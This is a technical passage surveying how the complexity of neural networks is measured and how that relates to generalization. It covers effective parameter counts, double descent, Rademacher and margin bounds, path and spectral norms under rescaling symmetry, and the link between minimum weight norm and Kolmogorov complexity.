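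Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the idea under MacKay's name for it, effective dimensionality:

N_eff = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + z),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and z is a positive constant. Directions with curvature far above z count as about 1, and flat directions count as about 0.

To test whether flat directions are unused, they trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate two classes of points in a plane. They then moved its weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along a mix of the 500 flattest directions. The network still labelled every point the same way. Moving the weights only 0.1 along the three most curved directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

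Maddox and colleagues also trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Once the training loss was close to zero, effective dimensionality rose and fell with the test loss, although they computed it from the training data alone. When they varied depth as well as width, wide, shallow networks fitted the data but had higher effective dimensionality and test loss than deeper ones. Wilson later gave a similar explanation of the second descent, in which larger models fit the data equally well but are more compressible.

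The measure tracks test loss only among networks that have nearly fitted their training data. It also changes when one layer of a ReLU network is scaled up and the next is scaled down by the same factor, even though the network still computes the same function. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterization.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, add that this measure can't explain double descent in linear regression, because it doesn't fall once there are more parameters than examples. The algebra supports this: XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and adding a feature can raise the eigenvalues of XXᵀ but never lower them, so the measure can't fall if z is fixed. Maddox and colleagues plotted a fall for a linear model fitted to 200 points, which is hard to reconcile with the algebra unless z or the scale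 of the features changed as features were added.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, returned to the original idea of sensitivity to labels instead of using the Hessian. They trained small networks on yes-or-no labels, flipped a few of the labels, retrained and recorded how far the predictions moved. Their count is the sum of these responses over the examples, as in ridge regression. The table shows some of their results for 200 examples with random labels and two inputs.

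| Hidden units | Weights | Effective number, yes-or-no inputs, weight decay 0.01 | Effective number, continuous inputs, weight decay 0.01 | Effective number, continuous inputs, weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3.69 | 10.16 | 5.02 |
| 5 | 21 | 3.74 | 22.44 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 41 | 3.73 | 39.06 | 6.62 |

Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so any function of them has at most four values to adjust, and adding hidden units cannot raise the effective number of parameters above four. With continuous inputs and weak weight decay, the effective number grows almost as fast as the number of weights, but stronger decay nearly stops this growth. A network with 41 weights can therefore have about 4, 7 or 39 effective parameters, depending on the data and the strength of the weight decay.

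The effective number of parameters can also exceed the actual number. A network with eight continuous inputs and ten hidden units has 101 weights, but Zhou and Landsittel measured an effective number of 178. This can't happen in linear regression. A nonlinear network can settle on a quite different solution after a small change in the labels, which may be why its predictions move more than its number of weights would suggest. The method is hard to apply to large networks because it relies on retraining. One variant took two million model fits for a single setting with 200 examples.

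### Counting at new inputs

All these counts describe how a model responds at its training examples. If a linear model past the interpolation threshold fits every label exactly, each fitted value changes one for one with its own label. The effective number of parameters then stays at n however many features one adds, so it can't account for a second descent.

Curth and colleagues therefore measured the response at new inputs. Many models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels,

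f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ,

where the weights wᵢ(x) depend on the input. (These are weights on labels, not a network's parameters.) If the labels contain independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the prediction has variance σ²‖w(x)‖². Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters on a set of inputs as

p_eff = n × the average of ‖w(x)‖² over those inputs.

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples has k weights of 1/k, so p_eff = n/k. For ordinary linear regression, p_eff equals p at the training inputs, as expected. In the earlier example with a single training point, both models give its label a weight of 1 at the training input. At the new input, the weight is 10 with one feature and 1.09 with two. Adding the second feature therefore leaves p_eff at 1 at the training input but reduces it from 100 to about 1.2 at the new input.

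They recalculated three of Belkin and colleagues' experiments, which used linear regression with random features, decision trees, and boosting (which adds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it). In all three, p_eff at the test inputs stopped rising at the peak in test error and then fell. When they plotted test error against p_eff, the second descent folded back over the first, leaving a roughly U-shaped curve.

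Curth and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't use p_eff. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single decision tree until it fitted the data, then averaged more and more trees of that size. Error peaked where they switched. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately. Error followed an ordinary U or L shape as a fixed number of trees grew, and it only fell as they added trees of a fixed size. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

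Curth and colleagues found the same kind of hidden switch in linear regression. With more features than examples, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on just n combinations of the features. Features beyond the nth don't increase the number of combinations to fit. They only improve the n combinations, which the method constructs without using the labels. By fitting fewer combinations and adding the surplus features earlier, Curth and colleagues moved the peak away from the interpolation threshold. They also produced several peaks by alternating between fitting more combinations and adding surplus features.

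The same three researchers extended the count to deep networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024). On CIFAR-10, too, they found that bigger networks don't necessarily learn more complex functions, as measured at test inputs.

### Is the count just the error under another name?

Allerbo and Schön object that p_eff at new inputs is in effect the test error, so it's no surprise that plotting one against the other removes the double descent. Their argument takes labels that are pure noise with mean zero and variance σ². The label y* at a new input is then independent of the prediction, and if the weights w don't depend on the labels, the expected squared error is

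E(y* − Σ wᵢyᵢ)² = σ² + σ²‖w‖².

Averaged over the test inputs, this is σ²(1 + p_eff/n), which is a straight-line function of p_eff.

The objection is strong where noise causes most of the error, as it does near the peak. But real labels also contain a pattern, which adds a third term to the error for how badly the model misses that pattern on average. p_eff leaves this term out, so it differs from the test error, and it can be computed without test labels. It seems fairest to call p_eff the noise-driven part of the error. It therefore helps locate the source of the peak, but it isn't an independent measure of complexity that explains why the peak occurs. The objection also doesn't affect the experiments that moved the peak, because they compared only test errors.

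### Feature-similarity complexity

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that doesn't involve the labels' noise. Let φ(x) be the list of features that a model computes for input x. If two inputs have nearly parallel feature vectors, the model can hardly treat them differently. If the vectors are perpendicular, it can adjust its output for one without affecting the other. Feature-similarity complexity is

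FC = 1 − the average of cos²(angle between φ(x) and φ(x′)),

taken over pairs of inputs. It is 0 if all the feature vectors are parallel and 1 if they are all perpendicular. A pair at an angle of 60 degrees has cos² = 0.25 and contributes 0.75. Allerbo and Schön prove that the measure rises with the degree of a polynomial model and falls as a nearest-neighbour method averages over more neighbours.

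For a neural network, φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the output at x. Because these gradients change during training, Allerbo and Schön average the complexity over all training steps, and steps that lowered the loss more count more in the average.

They then repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments. For random features and forests of decision trees, FC kept rising with model size, and double descent remained when they plotted test error against FC. For neural networks and boosting, double descent disappeared because FC fell as models grew beyond some size.

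The double descent in networks trained on MNIST may have been an artefact. Belkin and colleagues started each small network from the trained weights of the previous one but started the large networks from random weights, and the second descent began exactly where they switched. Allerbo and Schön also trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using random starting weights at every size. Double descent appeared there as a function of the number of hidden units, but again not as a function of FC. These experiments were small, with 1,000 training images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, networks with one hidden layer, and FC computed from 20 images at a time.

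Adding trees to a forest lowers p_eff at new inputs, because each prediction averages over more training labels and so passes on less of their noise. It also raises FC, because a forest of different trees divides the inputs more finely than one tree does. These results are compatible because FC measures how flexibly a model could respond, whereas p_eff measures how strongly its predictions depend on individual labels. Whether double descent "disappears" therefore depends partly on which of the two is called complexity.

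### Averaging sampled networks

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) kept the architecture fixed and changed how they produced predictions from it. They first trained five-layer image networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with standard stochastic gradient descent. They then used a sampling method that adds random noise to every training step, so the weights keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one. For each width, they ran this method eight times, took ten sets of weights from each run, and averaged the class probabilities from the resulting 80 networks.

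With 20 percent label noise, the test loss of the ordinary networks peaked sharply near the interpolation threshold, while the test loss of the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

The contrast between ordinary networks and averaged predictions was starkest when all the labels were random. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 1/10 for every class, which gives a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.303 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms). At width 14, near the peak, ordinary networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats. They typically gave the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800, so they were confidently wrong. The averaged predictions had the best possible loss, 2.303 nats. Both results come from the same architecture, with the same number of weights and VC dimension.

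Cheng and Spiegel connect this to capacity through an upper bound on how far the test loss exceeds its best possible value. One term in the bound is the unavoidable loss from not knowing which function in the set is the true one. This term can only grow as the set of functions grows, so it can't produce a peak followed by a descent. Another term is the extra loss from relying on one fitted network instead of averaging over all the plausible ones, which they argue is a major contributor to the peak. The random-label experiment supports their argument by ruling out the competing explanation that the networks can't represent the true pattern. When labels are random, the correct probability for every class is 1/10, and a network whose last layer is all zeros predicts exactly that. But they didn't measure the terms directly, and the bound may be far above the actual excess loss.

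Besides averaging, the sampling method differs from ordinary training by adding noise and a preference for certain sizes of weight. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged networks from ordinary training, using a slightly different version of the architecture. With 20 percent label noise, averaging 32 or more networks removed the peak in test error. With fully random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak in test loss but didn't remove it.

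## How weight norms measure complexity, and how the same function can have many norms

In the double descent experiments, the largest models did well because the fitting procedure chose small weights. The size of the weights is the second traditional measure of complexity. For linear models, limiting the length of the weight vector provably limits the generalization gap, however many weights there are. Similar theorems exist for deep networks, but in those networks weights of very different sizes can produce the same function.

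### Fitting random signs

The theory uses Rademacher complexity, the measure mentioned earlier of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. For n inputs, with E as the average over random signs εᵢ of +1 or −1, the formula is

Rad = E max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ).

A set with only one function has a complexity of zero, because that function disagrees with random signs as often as it agrees. A set that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 has a complexity of 1. A set of two functions, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, falls between these extremes. Its complexity is 1/2 with two inputs, because the two random signs match half the time, but only about 0.08 with 100 inputs.

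*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) derives the link to the generalization gap. The gap compares a function's average loss on the training examples with its average loss on fresh ones. Both sets of examples come from the same source, so we can pair them up and let a coin toss decide whether to swap each pair, without changing any probabilities. Finding the function with the largest gap then becomes a matter of fitting random signs. For losses between 0 and 1, *Deep learning* gives the result as

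½ Rad − √(log 2 / 2n) ≤ expected largest gap ≤ 2 Rad,

where Rad is the complexity of the set of losses. The left-hand inequality means that if Rad stays large, some function in the set must have a large gap.

For linear predictors, f(x) = w·x, the complexity takes only a few lines to work out. Rebeschini (2022), in *Rademacher Complexity. Examples*, goes through the steps. Suppose that w has length at most B and every input has length at most r. The sum of εᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals w·s, where s = Σ εᵢxᵢ. The best w has length B and points in the same direction as s, which gives B‖s‖. Now s is the end point of a random walk, whose ith step is xᵢ forwards or backwards. In the average of ‖s‖², the cross terms εᵢεⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) cancel, leaving Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nr². The average of ‖s‖ is therefore at most r√n, and dividing by n gives

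Rad ≤ B r / √n.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. With B = 5, r = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.05, whether w has ten entries or ten million.

However, the bound can still depend on the number of weights through r, the maximum length of the inputs. An input of d numbers between −1 and 1 can have a length of up to √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Rebeschini also derives a bound in which B limits the sum of the absolute weights instead of their length. This bound replaces r with √(2 log 2d), which is about 4.2 for the same images. But the sum of the absolute weights is usually larger than their length, so the second bound is not always better.

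### Why norms come with a margin

The labels a classifier assigns don't depend on the overall scale of its scores. Dividing w by 1,000 leaves the sign of w·x unchanged for every x, but makes the bound on Rad a thousand times smaller. If a small norm alone could guarantee a small classification error, shrinking w would give that guarantee to any classifier, including one that had memorized random labels.

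The proofs avoid this by using the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. (With two classes and a single score, the margin is the score times the correct label, +1 or −1.) They replace the error with a "ramp loss", which equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin γ. This loss is never smaller than the error. Its slope is 1/γ, so a small change in the score changes the loss by at most 1/γ times as much. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most the complexity of the scores divided by γ. For a linear classifier, this gives

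error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2Br/(γ√n) + a small term for unlucky samples.

With the numbers above and γ = 1, the middle term is 10 percentage points, and the last is about 4 points at 95 percent confidence. If we multiply w by 10, B and all the margins grow tenfold, so choosing γ = 10 gives the same guarantee as before. For a fixed w, a larger γ shrinks the middle term, but more training examples then have margins below γ.

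*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that rescaling the weights also invalidates bounds that depend on the margin alone, because it can make the margins as large as we like.

One still has to choose γ for a trained network. If γ is the smallest margin in the training set, a single odd example can determine it. In their 2017 comparison of complexity measures, Neyshabur and colleagues instead let a small share of the examples have margins below γ. They found similar results for any share between 0.1 and 10 percent.

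### Bartlett's argument about the size of the weights

The VC dimension counts a labelling however small the margin by which the network produces it. This is why the slightly rippled ReLU described earlier has an infinite VC dimension, even though its scores never exceed 2α for a tiny α. If we count only labellings with margins above 2α, the ripples no longer matter.

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, applied this idea to networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within fixed limits. Training doesn't only push scores to the correct side of zero. It usually pushes them towards targets of +1 and −1, so a well-fitted network classifies most training examples with room to spare. Suppose that the network has two layers and d inputs, and that the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most A. Bartlett proved that, with high probability,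 the error on new data is at most an estimate related to the squared training error, plus a term of order

A³ √((log d)/n),

ignoring some logarithmic factors. The number of hidden units doesn't appear, so the network can be as wide as we like.

The reason is that a wide network with small output weights behaves like a much narrower one. Suppose each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1. We can approximate the network's output by picking k hidden units at random, favouring those with large output weights, and averaging their outputs with the right signs and scale. Maurey's lemma implies that some choice of k units has a mean squared error of at most A²/k. With A = 2, 400 units are enough for a typical error of 0.1, whether the original network has a thousand hidden units or a million. If the margins are well above 0.1, this approximation also gets most labels right.

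The bound is very sensitive to A. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, ignoring constants, the extra term is about 0.10 when A = 2 and about 12.7 when A = 10. This sensitivity increases with depth. Bartlett's 1996 conference version, *For valid generalization*, gives a bound for ℓ layers in which A is raised to the power ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2, which is 15 for five layers.

Bartlett presented the result as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples can generalize, provided training finds small weights and a small squared error. He also took it as support for weight decay and early stopping, which both tend to keep weights small.

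### Norms for deep ReLU networks

ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so bounds for ReLU networks must track how much outputs can grow from layer to layer. For a network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L, researchers have mainly used three ways to combine the sizes of these matrices. All three multiply weights across layers instead of adding them.

The simplest uses the Frobenius norm of each matrix, ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measure is the product over layers divided by the margin:

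(‖W₁‖_F · ‖W₂‖_F · … · ‖W_L‖_F) / γ.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* that the Rademacher complexity is at most this product of norms times 2ᴸ⁻¹r/√n. The bound doesn't depend on width, but it doubles with every added layer. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) reduced the factor of 2ᴸ⁻¹ to roughly √L, which for ten layers is about 3 instead of 512. Sellke (2023) explains in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* that one can also remove the √L, but then the bound shrinks more slowly as the number of examples grows.

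The product of the layers' norms can still grow exponentially with depth. If each of ten layers has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product is 1,024. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* gets a guarantee that is fully independent of network size only by assuming that the product stays below a constant, which it describes as a strong assumption in practice.

The second measure uses the spectral norm, ‖W‖_σ, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the spectral norms limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply this product by a correction factor to get the spectral complexity,

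S = (Πᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_σ) · (Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖_rows / ‖Wᵢ‖_σ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where ‖·‖_rows is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, and the Mᵢ are reference matrices chosen before training, often all zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error is the share of training examples with margins below γ, plus a term proportional to

S r / (γ√n).

For one layer that outputs a single score, with M = 0, S is ‖w‖, so this bound has the same form as the linear bound.

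Suppose a network has ten layers, each with the 100-by-100 identity matrix as its weights, so it passes any positive input through unchanged. The identity matrix stretches nothing, so the product of the spectral norms is 1. But each layer's Frobenius norm is √100 = 10, so the Frobenius product is 10¹⁰. With the correction factor, S is about 3,160 if the Mᵢ are zero. If the Mᵢ are identity matrices, S is 0, which makes sense because the network then contains nothing learned from the data. Bartlett and colleagues suggest identity matrices as the reference for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their own input.

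They also proved that, for fixed data, limiting the product of spectral norms can't guarantee a Rademacher complexity below a constant times that limit. This lower bound doesn't include the correction factor, so it doesn't show how much of that factor is necessary.

The third measure, the path norm, follows every route from an input to an output and multiplies the weights along it. There are two common versions:

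ℓ₁ path norm = Σ over paths of |product of the weights|,

ℓ₂ path norm = √(Σ over paths of (product of the weights)²).

A network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs has about 4 trillion paths, but we can compute its ℓ₂ path norm without listing them. If we square every weight, remove the ReLUs and feed in an input of all ones, the outputs add up to the square of the norm.

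A large weight going into a unit hardly matters if all the weights coming out of it are small. The path norm takes this into account because it uses only the products of the weights along each path. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a bound proportional to the ℓ₁ path norm divided by √n. The bound doesn't depend on width, but it has a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Bounding the classification error again requires dividing by γ.

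They also noticed that the path norm fails to reflect the reuse of intermediate features, which many people consider one of the main advantages of depth. If a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, we can give each of those units its own copy of the hidden unit without changing any path product, so the path norm stays the same.

*Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) raised another objection, that the paths aren't independent. If a hidden unit has input weights a₁ and a₂ and output weights b₁ and b₂, its four path products are a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. When none of them is zero, any three determine the fourth. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a norm from a set of independent paths.

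### One function, many norms

Because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c, we can multiply the weights going into a ReLU layer by c and divide the weights coming out by c without changing the function the network computes. This rescaling symmetry also holds for each hidden unit separately.

A network with one hidden unit can compute the function 6·max(0, x) with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3. Its squared parameter norm, which weight decay penalizes, is 2² + 3² = 13. Multiplying the input weight by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 gives 20 and 0.3. The function is the same, but the squared parameter norm is now 400.09. The path norm and the product of spectral norms both remain 6, because 2 × 3 = 20 × 0.3 = 6.

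This invariance seems to make the path norm and the spectral product better measures than the parameter norm. But now add two hidden units to the original network, each with an input weight of 1, and give them output weights of 50 and −50. Their contributions, 50·max(0, x) and −50·max(0, x), cancel for every x, so the function is still 6·max(0, x). The ℓ₂ path norm becomes

√(6² + 50² + 50²) ≈ 71,

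and the spectral product becomes

√(2² + 1² + 1²) × √(3² + 50² + 50²) ≈ 2.45 × 70.8 ≈ 173.

The table gives these values along with two further ways to compute the same function. (The Frobenius product equals the spectral product here, because each weight matrix has only one row or one column.)

| Network computing 6·max(0, x) | Squared parameter norm | ℓ₁ path norm | ℓ₂ path norm | Spectral product |
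|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit, weights 2 and 3 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One hidden unit, weights 20 and 0.3 | 400.09 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weights 2 and 3, plus the cancelling pair | 5,015 | 106 | 71 | 173 |
| The same, with the pair rescaled to 10 and ±5 | 263 | 106 | 71 | 110 |
| 100 hidden units, each with weights 2 and 0.03 | 400.09 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |

Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the spectral product, but rescaling only the cancelling pair lowers it from 173 to 110 (fourth row). The path norms stay the same in both cases.

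In the last row, 100 identical units together replace one. Each path product is 0.06, so the ℓ₂ path norm is √(100 × 0.06²) = 0.6. Adding more copies would bring the norm closer to zero without changing the function. Bounds that use the ℓ₂ path norm therefore also have to include the number of hidden units. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used this kind of copying to prove that, in networks with three or more layers, limiting the length of each unit's incoming weight vector doesn't limit capacity unless one also limits the width.

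A norm that is invariant to rescaling therefore doesn't necessarily measure the function. All these norms use squares or absolute values, so opposing contributions increase the norm even when they cancel in the function. Choosing independent paths wouldn't help with the cancelling pair, because its two paths have no weights in common. Training is unlikely to produce an exactly cancelling pair, but partial cancellation is hard to avoid when many units with positive and negative output weights respond to the same inputs. The spectral product then overestimates how steep the function is. In the third row it is 173, although the slope never exceeds 6.

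The theorems are still correct in such cases, but their upper limit on the error is looser when the norm is larger than the function requires. A large norm therefore doesn't prove that the function is complex.

### Normalization layers

Most modern networks contain layers that remove the scale of the numbers passing through them. Batch normalization, for example, takes a unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose that the values are 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is about 0.82, so the layer outputs −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If we multiply the preceding weights by 10, the values become 10, 20 and 30, the mean 20 and the standard deviation 8.2. The outputs are the same as before. (In practice the layer adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes a negligible difference.)

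The weights before such a layer can therefore have any norm without affecting the function. If we compute the path norm and the spectral product from the raw weights, multiplying those weights by 10 also multiplies both measures by 10, because no later layer has to shrink to compensate. Dividing by the margin doesn't cancel this increase, since the margin stays the same.

Batch normalization has a partial remedy. After training, the layer uses a stored mean and standard deviation, so we can fold the division into the preceding weights and measure the norm of the resulting weights. Layer normalization, which is common in language models, recalculates the mean and standard deviation for every input, so there is no fixed number to fold in.

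In front of a normalization layer, weight decay doesn't restrict the network to simpler functions, so any benefit must come from a change in the course of training. One such change is in how fast the weights turn in direction. If multiplying the weights by c leaves the loss unchanged, it divides the gradient by c. A step with the same learning rate is then c times shorter, while the weights are c times longer, so their direction turns about c² times more slowly. Shrinking the weights makes their direction turn faster, much like raising the learning rate.

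### Weights that keep growing

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes and a margin of m, this equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by making the margins larger, even when the network already classifies every training example correctly.

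Suppose a two-layer network without biases classifies every training example correctly with a margin of 5. Its loss is about 0.0067. Multiplying all its weights by √2 doubles the margins to 10 and lowers the loss to about 0.000045. It also doubles the squared parameter norm, but doesn't change the predicted label of any input.

Neyshabur and colleagues noted in 2017 that the norm at the end of training mostly indicates how long the optimization ran. A stricter stopping rule gives a larger norm. They concluded that comparing the raw norms of networks trained with different optimizers is meaningless, because without a stopping rule all the norms would go to infinity. Weight decay can halt the growth, but the final norm then also depends on the strength of the penalty.

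### Dividing by the margin or taking the smallest norm

Dividing by the margin cancels this growth if the norm grows in proportion to the scores, as the product measures do. If we double every weight in a three-layer network without biases, the scores, the margins, the Frobenius product, the spectral product and the path norms all grow by a factor of 8. The squared parameter norm grows only by a factor of 4, so dividing it by the margin would make the network look half as complex as before, unless we first raised the squared norm to the power 3/2.

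Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of the image network AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or other regularization. The product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but this growth disappeared when they divided the product by the margins. The distribution of margins over the training examples, divided by the spectral complexity, also stabilized during training, although the weights did not.

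They also compared networks trained on true and random labels. The raw margins were similar, but after normalization the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as one would hope for a network that can't generalize. The normalized margin can thus detect a difference that doesn't show up in the architecture or the raw margins.

The margin can't correct for cancelling units, however, because they raise the norm and leave the scores alone. For these, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro's definition of a function's complexity is more useful. They take the smallest norm among all the weight settings that compute the function:

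complexity of f = min { norm of w : the network with weights w computes f }.

The smallest squared parameter norm of any two-layer network that computes 6·max(0, x) is 12, which occurs when both weights equal √6 ≈ 2.45 and there is no cancelling pair. Under this definition, the trained networks with squared norms of 13, 400.09 and 5,015 all have the same complexity.

The definition also connects the parameter norm to the Frobenius product. A sum of squares is smallest, for a given product, when the layers have equal norms. For two layers this means that

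½(‖W₁‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F²) ≥ ‖W₁‖_F · ‖W₂‖_F,

with equality when the layers are balanced. In the example, half of 13 is 6.5 and half of 400.09 is about 200, while the product is 6 in both cases. Since rescaling can always balance the layers of a ReLU network, the smallest squared parameter norm is exactly twice the smallest Frobenius product.

A practical alternative is to build the symmetry into the training algorithm. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur (2017) developed Path-SGD, which chooses each step by its effect on the path norm rather than on the length of the weight vector, so unbalanced weights no longer distort the step.

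Finding the smallest norm for a deep network would require searching every weight setting that computes the same function, and there is no practical way to do that. The norm of the trained weights is only an upper bound on this minimum. Networks with normalization layers also need a different definition of the minimum, because the weights before those layers can shrink towards zero without changing the function, so they would add nothing to the minimum however complicated the features they compute.

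## When small weights do mean a simple function

The clearest case for the norm as a measure of complexity comes from models whose smallest norm theorists can calculate directly. In linear regression with more features than examples, for instance, one formula gives the smallest-norm solution and another gives its expected error on new data. Support also comes from theorems that relate the smallest norm of a network to the length of a computer program, and from experiments on networks that begin to generalize long after they have memorized their training data. All of this evidence depends on conditions that a trained network may not meet.

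### Test error plotted against the norm

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, calculated how the norm and the test error change together in linear and random-feature regression. They saw the usual double descent when they plotted test error against the number of parameters, but it disappeared when they used the squared norm of the fitted weights instead.

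The simplest case has d independent, normally distributed input features with variance 1. The labels are β·x plus noise of variance σ², where the true weights β have squared length S. Least squares fits n examples, and if many solutions fit exactly, we take the one with the smallest norm. The excess error is the expected squared error on a new example minus σ², the part that no model can avoid. With fewer features than examples, the averages are

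squared norm = S + σ² d/(n − d − 1),

excess error = σ² d/(n − d − 1).

With more features than examples, they are

squared norm = S n/d + σ² n/(d − n − 1),

excess error = S (1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n − 1).

The terms with σ² come from fitting noise, which adds as much to the squared norm as to the error. The terms with S concern the true pattern. The smaller models recover all of it on average, but a smallest-norm solution with d > n recovers only the share n/d. (Wang and colleagues state their results for large samples, where the 1 in the denominators makes no difference.)

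The table gives the values for n = 100 and S = σ² = 1. In every row, the true pattern uses all d features, so no model lacks a relevant feature.

| Features | Squared norm from the pattern | Squared norm from noise | Total squared norm | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 0.91 | 11.11 | 12.02 | 11.20 |
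| 171 | 0.58 | 1.43 | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.01 |

As features are added, the error climbs to a peak near d = 100 and comes down again, and so does the norm. If N is the squared norm, eliminating d from the large-sample formulas leaves two curves:

excess error = N − S, for d < n,

excess error = √((N − S + σ²)² + 4Sσ²) − σ², for d > n.

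With the values in the table, the error rises with N along both curves. Beyond the peak, then, larger models have smaller norms and smaller errors, just as the norm-based theory suggests. (If the pattern is stronger than the noise, the second curve first falls, until N = S − σ², and then rises.)

But because there are two curves, the norm alone doesn't determine the error. The squared norm is almost the same with 50 features (2.02) as with 171 (2.01), but the excess error is 1.02 with 50 and 1.84 with 171. The larger model fits more noise and recovers less of the pattern. These two changes cancel out in the norm, but both increase the error.

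In this example, the smaller model has the lower error at every norm that both curves reach, because the square root in the second formula is always larger than N − S + σ². Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the larger of two models with the same norm does better. They derived this for random-feature regression in which the variances of the underlying features fall off as a power law, and, for the smaller models, only close to the interpolation threshold. There the error is roughly aN + b on both sides of the threshold, with the same slope a but a smaller b for the larger models. Their simulations of random-feature regression agree with this.

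Weight decay can even reverse the relationship between norm and error. In the same linear model, the best penalty is λ = dσ²/S, and with that penalty the large-sample result is

excess error = S − N.

Here a larger norm means a lower error, because the penalty limits how much noise the model fits, and the norm grows as the model recovers more of the pattern. A model with all-zero weights has the smallest possible norm, and its excess error is S.

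Wang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of various widths on 4,000 MNIST digits, with 20 percent of the labels corrupted. The squared parameter norm and the spectral complexity both kept growing with width, so test loss plotted against either one still showed double descent. The squared ℓ₂ path norm rose up to the threshold and then fell, which gave a curve much like the one for random features. But some of that fall may be unrelated to the function, since copying units also lowers this norm.

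### The smallest norm and the shortest program

One very general way to define a simple function is that a short program can compute it. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does so. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for one kind of network the smallest possible norm tracks this length:

smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K.

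Here θ is the vector of weights, each of which must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The theorem is about looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly to a growing context, which lets it run any program.

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has k nonzero weights. Each adds at least δ² to ‖θ‖², so k is at most ‖θ‖²/δ². If we remove the units that receive only zero weights, no weight matrix has more than about k columns, so log₂ k bits are enough to specify the column of each nonzero weight. Listing the weights row by row then takes about k log₂ k bits. This list, together with a fixed program that simulates the network, is a program for the function, so K can't be much more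 than k log₂ k.

The second half turns a program into a network by storing it in the positions of the nonzero weights. The positions of k nonzero entries in a b × b matrix can store about k log₂(b²/k) bits. A small circuit steps through the matrix, reads the bits and runs them as a program. For very long programs, k is about K/log₂ K, which matches the first half.

Convergence to this limit can be slow. For a program of 2²⁰ (about a million) bits, the formula gives about 52,000 nonzero weights, but Musat's construction as written uses about 387,000.

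Because the step δ is fixed, a small norm in this theorem amounts to having few nonzero weights. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary trained network are small but nonzero, so its norm can be far above the minimum. For example, a network might have 100,000 weights of size 0.1, stored in steps of 0.001 between −1 and 1. Then ‖θ‖²/δ² is a billion, and the proof limits the program's length to about 30 billion bits. But each weight has only 2,001 possible values, so writing them all down takes about 1.1 million bits.

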